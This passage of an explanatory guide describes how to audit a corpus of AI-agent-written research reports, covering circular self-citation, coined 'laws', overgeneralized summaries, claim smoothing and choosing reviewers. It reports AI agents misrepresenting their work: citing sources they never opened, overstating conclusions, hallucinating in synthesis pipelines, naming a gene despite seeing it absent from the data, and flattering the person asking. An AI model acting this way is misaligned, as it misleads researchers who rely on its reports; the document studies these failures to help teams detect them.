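| 72, the synthesis that named the law | 17 and 58 | None | Extends the claim from one model to all small models |
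| 81 | Nothing | Runs on two models, with no loss of accuracy | Contrary data that nobody cites |
| 90 | 72 | Results from three models | New data |
| 104 | 72 and the findings page | None | Repeats the claim |

Tools for recording such links have existed for years. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a machine-readable vocabulary for citations, and *Micropublications* describes a way to link a claim to the data and methods that support it. A language model could draft the table, but someone should check the link types against the reports, because deciding whether a citation strengthens a claim requires reading both the citing and the cited text.

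The auditor should also check whether the agent opened the report it cited. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* discusses authors who learn about an original paper from an intermediate one and then cite only the original. An agent does the same when it copies a reference to report 17 from report 58 without opening report 17, and the direct link makes it look as though the agent checked the root source. This is hard to detect with human authors, but an agent's log normally lists the files it opened, so the auditor can check whether report 17 is among them.

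The framework cites five reports for the law: 17, 58, 72, 90 and 104. The auditor now merges those that share a root source. Reports 58, 72 and 104 lead only to report 17 or to the findings page, so they don't count as separate evidence. That leaves two sets of runs, from reports 17 and 90. The auditor compares their run identifiers, models, training scripts and test sets, because a fault in a shared script would affect both. If report 90 includes the model from report 17, the two sets of results are partly dependent.

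The last step is to delete every internal citation and examine the evidence that remains. The average losses in reports 17 and 90 both have intervals that include zero. Even assuming the effect size that best fits each result, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.9 for report 17 and 2.2 for report 90. Multiplying these ratios raises a prior of 10% to at most about 32%. That figure is generous because it treats the two results as fully independent, and including report 81 would lower it further. An agent that counted the framework's five citations as separate results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have reached 96%.

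If no evidence had remained, the claim would be a hypothesis, however many reports cited it. A claim can pass this audit with one good root source, because a large, careful experiment doesn't become less convincing when 40 reports repeat it.

Auditing every claim in 200 reports this way would take too long, so the auditor could sensibly start with the 12 coined laws, then check the reports that most citation paths pass through. If the corpus resembles Greenberg's network, these will be a handful of synthesis reports, which may also contain errors that agents introduced when merging documents.

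### Why agents should still cite their own reports

Banning internal citations would make the corpus harder to audit. Report 58's citation accurately records that the agent that wrote it relied on report 17. Without the citation, report 58 would contain the same claim with no trace of where it came from. Internal citations also save work, since a later agent can refer to a method or a data set without describing it again or rerunning the experiment.

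The shared-memory test with Claude Opus 5 agents suggests that relying on earlier reports doesn't necessarily spread errors. Self-citation becomes misleading only when someone counts it as confirmation. Agents in Station must meet a five-citation rule for new projects whether or not the papers support the idea, so a citation count can mean very little.

The team can prevent much of the confusion by having agents label each internal citation as they write it. "Relies on" would mean the new report takes the earlier claim for granted, and "tests" would mean it adds data that could have contradicted the claim. Only citations labelled "tests" could count as further evidence, and only after a check that the data are new. The "relies on" labels help the team find affected reports when an earlier one turns out to be wrong. If an agent corrects report 17 to include the two missing runs, a search for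 these labels will find reports 58 and 72 directly, and report 104 one step later.

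## Test named laws and newly coined terms

An internal citation shows the reader which report to open, but once a claim has a name, agents can use it without citing anything. A later report in the invented corpus might attribute a result to "the Repetition Law", and the reader would have to work out where the law came from and what supports it.

Coined names are useful because they are short enough to survive when an agent compresses its memory, and because they give every report on a subject the same search term. Kepler's laws, for example, summarized many observations of the planets in a few statements that any astronomer could reuse.

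The name "the Repetition Law" leaves out that the pattern was seen in only three runs of one model, and the word "law" makes it sound general. When an old concept gets a new name, agents may never find the existing research on it. A name can also be mistaken for an explanation. Saying that a model lost a skill "because of the Repetition Law" gives no cause, just as saying that a bird builds its nest "by instinct" only labels the behaviour.

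### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have worried about this for over a century and have names for the two mistakes. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures are equivalent because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives an example of each. Two questionnaires are meant to measure "orderliness", but one has questions about doing unexpected things and the other about losing things. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" sound like different traits, but the statement "I finish whatever I begin" could be used to measure either. Psychology now has more than 38,000 named constructs, and researchers seldom use most of them.

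An agent team can easily make both mistakes. Suppose one agent measures "forgetting" as a drop in accuracy on the old task, and another measures it as worse prediction of old text. A law of forgetting that combines their results is a jingle. If a third agent calls the drop in accuracy "skill erosion", the new name is a jangle, and a reader may count one finding twice.

In an earlier paper, *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), the same two researchers searched for these mistakes in 459 personality scales. They used a language model to measure how similar the scales' labels and questions were, then looked for pairs with similar labels but different questions, or the reverse. They found 340 possible jingles and 164 possible jangles. In one jangle, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale shared seven questions.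 The counts depend on the researchers' cutoffs for similarity, so the output is best used as a list of pairs to inspect. An auditor could make the same kind of list for a corpus by comparing the coined names with the definitions or code behind them.

Merging names only partly solves the problem. When Wulff and Mata regrouped the scales under 68 labels instead of 277, they more than halved the number of suspect pairs, but 215 of the remaining 228 were jingles. *Beyond redundancy* argues that jingles get less attention because standard statistical tools are good at detecting redundant measures.

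### Old findings in new words

Language models asked for new ideas are prone to jangles, which are new names for existing ideas. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites work by Gupta and Pruthi, who found that models reproduced existing methods with the terms changed and the parts reordered.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another model would notice an old idea presented as new. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to disguise 95 published machine-learning papers as 380 new-looking research proposals. The disguises ranged from changing only the voice to rebuilding the argument from a different theoretical starting point and replacing exact figures with general ones. The researchers then ran nine novelty checks on each proposal, with the original paper included in a pool of at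 most 20.

A check that compares words caught only 85 of the 380. Seven of the eight checks that use a language model caught at least 338, but several of them rejected nearly everything. One caught all 380 and still rejected 359 after the researchers removed the original papers from the pool. It also rejected 96% of a set of ideas that scientists later published, at least in part.

The best balance came from the researchers' own check, ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into a few claims about its problem, method, resources and results. It compares each claim with the closest earlier ones and gives the whole list to a judge model. ClaimNov caught 367 of the disguised papers and rejected 1.5% of the ideas that scientists later published. When Liu and colleagues made a single established claim enough for rejection, it rejected 56.8% of those published ideas. An auditor should therefore compare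 a coined law with earlier work claim by claim, and expect some of its parts to be old. It also helps if the check names the earlier work, because a bare verdict of "not novel" can't be verified.

Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguises and judged them, which may have made the task easier. The larger limitation is that the original paper was already in the pool, so the checks did not include searching for it.

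### Searching for a term that nobody else uses

Earlier work on an idea is hard to find by searching only for the idea's new name. If nobody outside the corpus uses that name, the search will return little except pages by whoever coined it.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how AI search tools handle topics on which almost nothing reliable exists. They created 56 such topics, some of them built around made-up terms such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers, and 28.6% of the answers cited it. Of the 149 answers that cited the page or used its content, only 26.8% included a warning or expressed any doubt.

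The researchers studied deliberate deception, but someone who coins a term in good faith creates the same gap. The problem is probably worse inside a corpus, because every report is indexed so that agents can find it. On the open web, brand-new pages that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared in the answers.

### How well machine-written laws predict new results

The largest test of laws written by a language model is in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper describes Theorizer, a system that reads papers and writes theories. Each theory usually contains one or two laws, each with a stated scope and a list of evidence. The researchers drew 100 questions from 50 papers on AI and language processing. For each question, Theorizer looks for up to 100 papers and has GPT-5 mini,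 a cheap model, extract the relevant results. GPT-4.1, now an old model, then writes and revises the theories. Theorizer produced 2,856 theories from 13,744 source papers.

Jansen and colleagues varied whether the prompt asked for accurate or novel laws, and whether GPT-4.1 had the papers or worked from memory. They tested the laws on papers from July to December 2025, which were too recent for Theorizer to have used. A language model turned each law into about five predictions and specified the comparison a paper had to make to count as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each paper as supporting a prediction, contradicting it or not testing it. A law's precision is the share of papers supporting each prediction, among those that tested it, averaged over the law's predictions.

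| | Accurate laws, from memory | Accurate laws, with papers | Novel laws, from memory | Novel laws, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's estimate that the law is true | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Measured precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Share of laws with any relevant evidence | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Number of laws with any relevant evidence | 515 | 467 | 34 | 121 |

When the prompt asked for accuracy, GPT-4.1 slightly underestimated the chance that its laws were true. When the prompt asked for novelty and the model had no papers, it estimated that chance at 0.67, but the measured precision was 0.34. The measured precision rests on only 34 laws and 47 papers, but if each law counts as one independent case, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.50, still well below the model's estimate. The other 96% of these laws had no relevant evidence, so nobody knows how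 many are true. Measured precision may also be too high in all four groups, because scientists often don't publish negative results.

Reading the papers raised the precision of the novel laws to 0.61. A team that asks its agents for new laws and lets them read mostly their own reports is probably closer to the condition without the papers, where precision was lower.

Precise wording does not show that a law is sound. On a ten-point scale, Sonnet 4.5 rated the novel laws as the most specific, at about 8, but the least supported by evidence, at 2.0 for those written from memory and 3.5 for those written with papers. The weakness of the accurate laws is that they more often extended known effects than proposed new ones. A judge model compared 100 accurate laws written with papers against those papers, and rated 36% as proposing a new effect and 82% as extending the scope of a known one. The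 scope is therefore the first thing to check when an agent presents a familiar effect as a new law.

The researchers also submitted each of nine questions repeatedly and counted duplicate laws, using GPT-5 mini to judge what counted as a duplicate. Working from memory, GPT-4.1 soon produced nothing but duplicates. It repeated itself less when given papers. Of the laws it wrote from memory, 68% had a duplicate among 40 theories written with papers. If five agents running on the same model propose the same law, an auditor may learn more about the model than about the world from their agreement.

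Language models wrote these laws, derived the predictions and graded the evidence, and one worked example shows how this can go wrong. The "Multi-Agent Social Presence Law" holds that AI tutoring systems that simulate several characters, such as a teacher and classmates, engage students more. It received a perfect precision of 1.0, but only one of the 14 papers examined supplied any evidence, and a single graph in that paper counted as support for two predictions.

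The first prediction was that more varied roles increase engagement or social presence. The grading instructions required a paper that varied the roles and measured one of those outcomes, but the graph showed the number of agents and the level of students' thinking, so it should not have counted. The second prediction was that too many agents do harm, and the judge cited the decline at the right-hand end of the same graph as evidence. GPT-4.1 had labelled the law "new", but the later novelty check found three or four papers that had already reported the effect.

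### Ten named phenomena from a group chat

A public deposit by David Tom Foss raises similar questions about names for agent behavior. In late 2025, Foss built AICQ, a group chat in which more than 22 language models from six providers talked to each other and ran code with no set workflow. The deposit covers 43 sessions, with 5,984 messages and 1,234 code executions. It reports 213 findings, defines 10 named phenomena and makes 13 predictions it describes as falsifiable. It includes the message database and gives file paths, line numbers and run identifiers, so others can check the findings against the record.

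The logs are enough to show that something happened once, but naming it as a phenomenon takes more evidence. Someone would need to write a definition, have two people independently apply it to all 43 sessions, and count how often the pattern occurs. They would also need to check whether agents could read earlier sessions, because copied occurrences are not independent evidence of a pattern.

Logs alone can't establish what caused a result or where an idea came from. Foss reports that one agent caused a performance improvement of 55% to 76% "through social pressure alone". Testing that would take repeated runs of the same task with and without the pressure. Foss also reports that agents invented Darwinian evolution from scratch, in code from at least six sessions. Programmers have used evolutionary algorithms for decades and the models have surely read about them, so a new name would need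 evidence that the agents' version differs from the known ones. The 13 predictions are a good place to start, since anyone can test them by running new sessions.

### A law that rests on four runs

These cases suggest a test that an auditor can apply to any coined law:

1. Restate the law without its name or any other coined term.
2. Define each variable so that someone else could measure it.
3. State the scope the evidence covers.
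4. Search for the restated claim in the words outsiders would use.
5. Look for a counterexample where the law is most likely to fail.
6. Predict a new result that a rival explanation would not predict.

Suppose report 146 in the invented corpus contains the Anchor Law: "Language models keep their old skills once replay reaches the anchor point." The agent defines the anchor point as the share of old examples at which models keep their old skills. It bases the law on four runs of one model, in which old examples made up 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the new training data. Accuracy on the old task was 81% before the runs and 74%, 75%, 79% and 80% after them.

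Without the coined term, the law is only that models keep their old skills at the share of old examples where they keep them, which is circular in the same way as the "coordination depth" example. The agent presumably means that replay does little below some threshold share and much more once the share reaches it. That claim could be false, so it is worth testing.

The auditor then has to define the variables. The share could be of examples or of tokens. "Keeping" a skill might mean staying within two points of the original accuracy on the test split, in which case the 10% run only just qualifies. The experiments cover one small model, one pair of tasks and one seed per setting, so the auditor has to change "language models" to "this model".

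Even within that scope, the evidence is weak. The three runs behind report 17 differed only in their seeds, and their results had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the new runs vary as much, chance alone gives the difference between any two of them a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which is larger than the step from 75% to 79%.

A search for "anchor point" would find report 146 and whatever cites it. Researchers outside the corpus call the loss of old skills "catastrophic forgetting" and the remedy "rehearsal" or "experience replay", and they have known for decades that mixing in old examples helps. Only the threshold might be new. An auditor who doesn't know the field's vocabulary can give a fresh agent the restated claim, without the name, and ask what specialists would call it. Comparing a Theorizer law with about 70 papers cost $2.46, so checking all 12 laws in the corpus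 would cost about $30.

The law is most likely to fail when the old and new tasks are very different, because even 20% replay may be too little, or when they are so similar that the model forgets nothing even without replay. The auditor should first search the existing logs for such cases, since another agent may already have tested one.

The obvious rival to the Anchor Law's prediction is diminishing returns, where the first 5% of old examples helps more than the next 5%. The law predicts the opposite for the range the agent tested. In the four runs, the first 5% added one point and the next 5% added four, which favours the law, but noise could easily have produced this result. At the same noise level, the team would need about 16 runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference between 5% and 10%. Detecting that difference wouldn't be enough to confirm the law,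 because replay could also help gradually. To detect that the second step is three points larger than the first, the team would need about 84 runs at each of three settings, or roughly 250 in all.

The team may well decide this isn't worth the computing time. If so, the corpus should keep the four accuracies, with the model and tasks they came from, and drop the law.

### When a new name is justified

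Names for runs, data sets and training scripts, such as "Run 412", need little justification because they don't imply anything about the world and reports would be hard to follow without them. A name for a concept or a law should need a stronger justification.

The first condition for a new term is that a search using outsiders' vocabulary finds no existing term that fits. Similar terms don't always mean the same thing, though. Wulff and Mata note that feeling stressed and having high levels of stress hormones in the blood are closely related, but a theory may need to distinguish them. *Beyond redundancy* also warns that treating every new concept as a duplicate can erase real distinctions.

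Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, offers a way to test with data whether two concepts are distinct. The researcher states in advance which outside measures should correlate equally with both concepts and which should correlate differently, then compares the correlations. An agent that wants to keep "skill erosion" separate from "forgetting" could predict that only one of them depends on the learning rate. If both respond the same way to everything the team varies, one name is enough.

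The definition also must not be circular, which rules out "anchor point" as report 146 defines it. The team should use a law's name only after the law has predicted a new result on models that weren't used to formulate it. Until then, a plain description such as "replay result, one model, four runs" works as well in a search and shows the scope.

If a law fails the test, the auditor should search the whole corpus for its name as well as for citations to the report that introduced it. Otherwise, reports that use the name without a citation will continue to present the law as established.

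## Judge the framework that claims to unite the findings

Suppose report 200, the last in the invented corpus, offers a framework that explains all 12 laws with the single idea that a system has limited capacity, so new material pushes out old. The Repetition Law is supposed to hold because repeating the new data gives the new task more capacity, and the Anchor Law because replay reserves capacity for the old task. In this framework, larger teams make more errors because their agents' contexts fill up as they merge their work.

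An auditor who has tested every law still has to test the framework, because merging findings can add errors that none of the separate reports contain. For example, "capacity" means a model's parameters in the first two explanations but an agent's context in the third, so the framework may be treating two different things as one because they share a name. If the reports it draws on count the same evidence more than once, the framework does too.

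### How qualifications disappear

Language models tend to broaden scientific claims when they summarise them. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They looked for conclusions that applied a result to a whole category of people or things, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one study found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

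Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. With a plain request for a summary, the number rose to 40 in the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 in those by ChatGPT-4o and 89 in those by LLaMA 3.3. Across three prompts, summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 had broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the originals did, while those by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. For the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by models as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

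All ten models are now out of date, and Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether statements went beyond the original, not whether the broader ones were justified. But newer models may share the tendency. In the follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated unqualified generalisations more highly than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such generalisations for reporting science.

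A source's abstract may also omit qualifications that appear in the full paper. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in research evaluating AI generalize from results about particular models to claims about AI as a whole. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An agent that builds a framework from abstracts may therefore start from overstated claims.

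A framework draws on many documents, which gives an agent more ways to overstate. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the whole body of cited evidence justifies. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary results. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

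The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more varied with the set of questions, from 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough because, in a check on 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Some of the smoothed conclusions combined results that nobody had tested together. One report recommended using three techniques at once to keep a large model fast, although its sources covered each technique only in particular settings. Report 200 could make the same mistake by recommending less repetition together with 10% replay, since no run in the corpus had tried both. Other reports extended a result beyond the experiment's conditions or treated an open problem as solved.

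The agents often hadn't read the qualifications they left out. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, both relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues tried to fix the omissions by supplying the full documents and by adding instructions to match each claim to its evidence.

| Condition | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
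|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling older models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Instructions seem to help more when they are specific about what to look for and the agent has the text it needs to follow them.

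Agents can also leave out whole results. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) reports that weaker models, even when given all the relevant sources, wrote sparse, high-level accounts that missed many of the required points. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents pursuing a single objective are likely to discard anomalous results instead of learning from them. In the invented corpus, the obvious candidate for omission is report 81's finding that two models lost no accuracy. The audit of the Repetition Law already found this result, so the auditor only has to check whether the framework mentions it.

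### Where the mistakes enter

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a study from August 2026, provides the best evidence on which step of a synthesis goes wrong. It covers three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which search the web and write reports with citations. In each system, searcher agents condense what they find, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The study ran 20 questions through each system and sampled up to ten sentences per type of agent for each question.

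A judge model, GPT-5 mini, checked each sentence only against the material the agent had received. If that material didn't fully support the sentence, the judge labelled it a hallucination. If the support came from material that had no citation, the judge labelled the sentence "uncited input reliance". A supported sentence could also fail because it had no citation of its own or because its citations covered only part of the support. The procedure's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

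| What the agent wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract copied from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all documents from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

In AI-Q, the error rate rose from 3.8% for material from one document to 62.0% for summaries across documents. That comparison exaggerates the effect of combining documents, because the single-document extracts were copied word for word and could fail only by losing necessary context, while the summaries could also fail on their citations. The single-document summaries in the other two systems are a fairer comparison. Their error rates were 0.9% and 14.9%, still far lower than for most text that drew on several documents.

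The study also has evidence against the idea that invention increases at every step. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researchers' mistakes but only 31% of the orchestrator's. Multiplying these shares by the error rates implies that about 56% of the researchers' sentences and 10% of the orchestrator's contained hallucinations. In MS-Agent, none of the orchestrator's mistakes were hallucinations. This may be because both systems used a stronger model for the orchestrator than for the earlier agents. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations.

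An orchestrator that invents little can still write a false report. The check treats whatever an agent receives as correct, so an orchestrator passes if it accurately repeats a claim that a researcher made up. In one case, a searcher made up a claim and the next two agents repeated it accurately.

The researchers also traced errors in the final reports, and attributed 84.7% of those in AI-Q to the orchestrator, the last step. They started there and worked backward, stopping at the first fault, so a missing citation at that step can hide a fabrication from an earlier one. The figure is therefore better evidence that the orchestrator needs checking than that the earlier steps are safe.

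One remedy was to give AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the quality score hardly changed. The standard errors were about four points, so chance may explain some of that gain. But the change takes little effort, and a team can do the same by giving the agent that writes the framework the results sections and run records instead of earlier syntheses.

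### Twelve laws at 80% each

A framework can be improbable even if each of its laws is probable. Suppose each of the 12 laws has an 80% chance of being true and the laws are independent. The chance that all 12 are true is

0.8¹² ≈ 0.069, or 6.9%

On average, 9.6 of the 12 would be true, so a framework that needs all of them is probably false even though most of them are true. The chance of repeated success can fall just as quickly. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in two of their hypothesis-driven domains, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt dropped below 5% within four to six attempts.

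Laws from one corpus are rarely independent. Suppose all 12 rely on the same evaluation script, which has a 90% chance of being sound, and all 12 are false if it is faulty. For each law to keep its 80% chance of being true, it must have an 8 in 9 chance when the script is sound. The chance that all 12 are true is then 0.9 × (8/9)¹², or about 22%. The shared script makes it more likely that all 12 are true, but it also creates a 10% chance that all 12 are false. If the laws were independent, that chance would be about 4 in a billion.

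If the laws were either all true or all false, the chance that all were true would be 80%. But if two of the laws contradict each other, the chance that all 12 are true is zero.

A framework may not need every law, and that can matter more than dependence. These are the chances with independent laws at 80% each:

| What the framework needs | Chance that it has it |
|---|---|
| All 12 laws | 6.9% |
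| At least 10 of the 12 | 56% |
| At least 8 of the 12 | 93% |
| Three particular laws | 51% |

The auditor can find out which laws a framework needs by removing one at a time and checking whether the main conclusion still follows. A framework can't be more likely than the least likely law it needs. The evidence in the corpus raised the probability of the Repetition Law to at most about 32%, so if report 200 depends on that law, its probability is also at most about 32%. Its actual probability will be lower, because the idea of capacity could be wrong even if all 12 laws were right.

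### When unification counts as evidence

Explaining 12 laws with one idea may be less impressive than it seems, because a vague enough idea can explain almost anything. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1970) proposed a way to tell whether a theory is making progress or only absorbing results. He judges a series of versions of the theory, which he calls a research programme in his wider work. The series is progressive if each version predicts some new, unexpected fact and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise.

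The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the return of Halley's comet as a leading example. Halley used Newton's mechanics and observations of part of the comet's path to calculate when and where it would reappear, and no rival theory could match that precision. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. In his account, it predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and Marxists came up with an explanation after it happened in Russia instead.

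Suppose the first version of report 200 stated that repeating the training data makes small models forget. An agent then noticed report 81 and added that models with "spare capacity" are an exception. If the only sign of spare capacity is that a model didn't forget, the new version rules out less than the old one and predicts nothing new. Lakatos calls this a content-decreasing reinterpretation. The addition would be progress if the agent could measure spare capacity before training and predict which models would forget. An auditor can compare saved versions of the report to check whether each revision added a prediction or removed one.

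More examples of the same kind don't count as new facts. Lakatos points out that going from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" leads only to more white swans. If report 200 predicts only that a seventh small model will also forget, the framework earns no extra credit, because the Repetition Law already predicts that. Old results can count, because Lakatos includes them in his sense of "prediction". So a team can set aside 20 reports before an agent writes the framework, then test whether the framework predicts their results. The agent must not have seen those results anywhere else, including in summaries.

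This standard lets a team keep a framework after the first contrary result. For decades, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. A degenerating programme can also recover. But Lakatos sets no deadline, which makes an auditor's job harder because defenders of a failing framework can always ask for more time. The team can set its own limit by deciding how many new predictions to test before it stops building on the framework.

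### What only a synthesis can find

The best defence of report 200 is that some patterns appear only when someone compares many reports. Reports 17, 81 and 90 together cover up to six models, and none of them alone provides much evidence about small models in general. Suppose there are six different models, and the two in report 81 are both the largest and the only ones that kept their accuracy. A reader of any single report couldn't notice this pattern. If size made no difference, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two unaffected models were also the two largest.

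That is a useful lead, but an agent that also compared the models by age, architecture and training data had several chances to find a coincidental pattern. Anthropic's experiment with facts divided among four agents also supports pooling.

A synthesis can keep these benefits if it shows the disagreements. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the evidence that their two search agents had collected for and against each conclusion, grouped by topic, and asked them to revise their reports. Scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 for a revision without new material. The revised reports were two to three times as long, so some of the gain may come from covering more.

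### One experiment for three explanations

An auditor should first ask which results a framework rules out. Lakatos sums up the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of intellectual honesty as specifying in advance what would make one give up a position. Report 200 doesn't do this for its framework. The auditor can ask the agent that wrote the report to define capacity and to name a result that would prove the framework wrong.

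If the agent defines capacity as room for distinct examples, the framework makes a prediction that can be compared with its own laws and with the simpler explanation that longer training on a new task causes more forgetting. The simpler explanation fits report 17 equally well, because repeating the data four times also made the training longer.

The test proposed earlier for the Repetition Law can distinguish between these explanations. The team could train one group of models on 1,000 different examples and another on 250 examples shown four times each, training both groups for the same number of steps.

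- The Repetition Law predicts more forgetting with the repeated examples.
- The capacity framework predicts more forgetting with the different examples, because there are more of them to store.
- The simpler account predicts no difference.

The framework therefore contradicts one of the laws it was supposed to explain. Nobody could see this while "capacity" was undefined. As with the Anchor Law, detecting a four-point difference would take about 16 runs per group. If the groups show no difference, the simpler account does as well as the framework, at least to within four points.

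A less demanding test of the whole framework uses the 20 reports that the team set aside. One fresh agent gets the framework, and another gets a plain list of the results the framework was based on. Both predict the findings of those reports. If the agent with the list predicts equally well, the framework adds nothing to the results.

The auditor should also test whether the framework depends on the reports, since a model could have written much of it from memory. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked agents 18 questions about cell data, then repeated them with the decisive evidence removed or reversed. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They met all three of these conditions only 41% of the time: answering correctly, reacting when the evidence was removed, and following the evidence when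 it was reversed. One agent noticed that the gene it was going to name was missing from the data but named it anyway.

In a test with ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. An auditor can adapt this test by copying the main reports, removing the names of the laws, reversing a few central results, and asking a fresh agent to synthesize the altered copies. If the agent writes much the same framework, the reports didn't determine its content. The copies have to stay outside the corpus, or another agent may cite them.

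Before running experiments, a team can ask a strong model with no memory of the project to assess the framework. It helps to present the framework as someone else's work, because models tend to flatter the person asking. It also helps to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. The team shouldn't send a critical answer back to the agent that wrote the framework, since that agent may persuade the team to dismiss it. Even a model new to the project may praise a polished essay, and a prompt that asks it to screen out cranks can make it reject the same essay. Its specific objections are more useful than its verdict because the team can check them.

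Requiring every framework to make new predictions could also exclude good work. It is useful to describe observations, or to find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one. Darwin's theory explained a wide range of known facts long before biologists could test many of its consequences. A framework that only organises known results can therefore be worth keeping, but the auditor should judge it as a summary, which must be shorter than the results it covers and omit none of them. Report 200 would fail that test too if it omitted report 81.

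## Choose reviewers and measure what they miss

One person would need more than two years to check a corpus of 200 reports, so models will have to do most of the checking. Agents may then label a report "reviewed", or even "approved by three reviewers". Such a label is useful only if the reviewers would probably have noticed a serious error, and a team can measure how often they notice one.

### Five kinds of reviewer

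Reviewers differ in what they know and which files they can open. In this table, a generalist is a careful researcher from another field.

| Reviewer | What it can check | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own model, in a fresh context | Gaps in the argument, contradictions, unclear writing | Mistakes that this model tends to make |
| A different model | The same things, with somewhat different habits | Anything the text gives no sign of |
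| A model with the code, logs and results | Whether numbers and descriptions match the runs | A poor experiment that the report describes accurately |
| A human generalist | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Details buried in the files, and earlier work in the field |
| A domain expert | Whether the data and comparisons suit the question, and whether the result is new | Mismatches with the files, unless the expert has time to open them |

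### Why three approvals can be worth little more than one

If three reviewers each caught 60% of the errors in a report, and missed errors independently, only 6.4% of the errors (0.4³) would get past all three.

Three copies of one model are unlikely to do that well. Suppose 30% of the errors are ones the model never notices, and each copy independently catches six out of seven of the rest. One copy still catches 60%. Three copies together catch just under 70%, so the second and third approvals add very little, and even a hundred copies can't catch more than 70%.

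Using a different model helps only if the blind spot comes from the model rather than from the material it was given. Three models from three companies could all approve report 23 if they read only its text, because nothing in the text shows that the 84.2% came from the validation split. Reviewers also aren't independent if they read each other's verdicts before writing their own.

Giving copies of a model different roles may not help much. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in six research grant proposals and compared three ways of reviewing them with a language model. Reviewing one section at a time detected more weaknesses than either a single pass through the whole proposal or a "Council of Personas", in which the model imitated a panel of experts. Six proposals are a small sample, but a team can easily try the section-by-section method on its own reports.

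### 117 papers with and without their files

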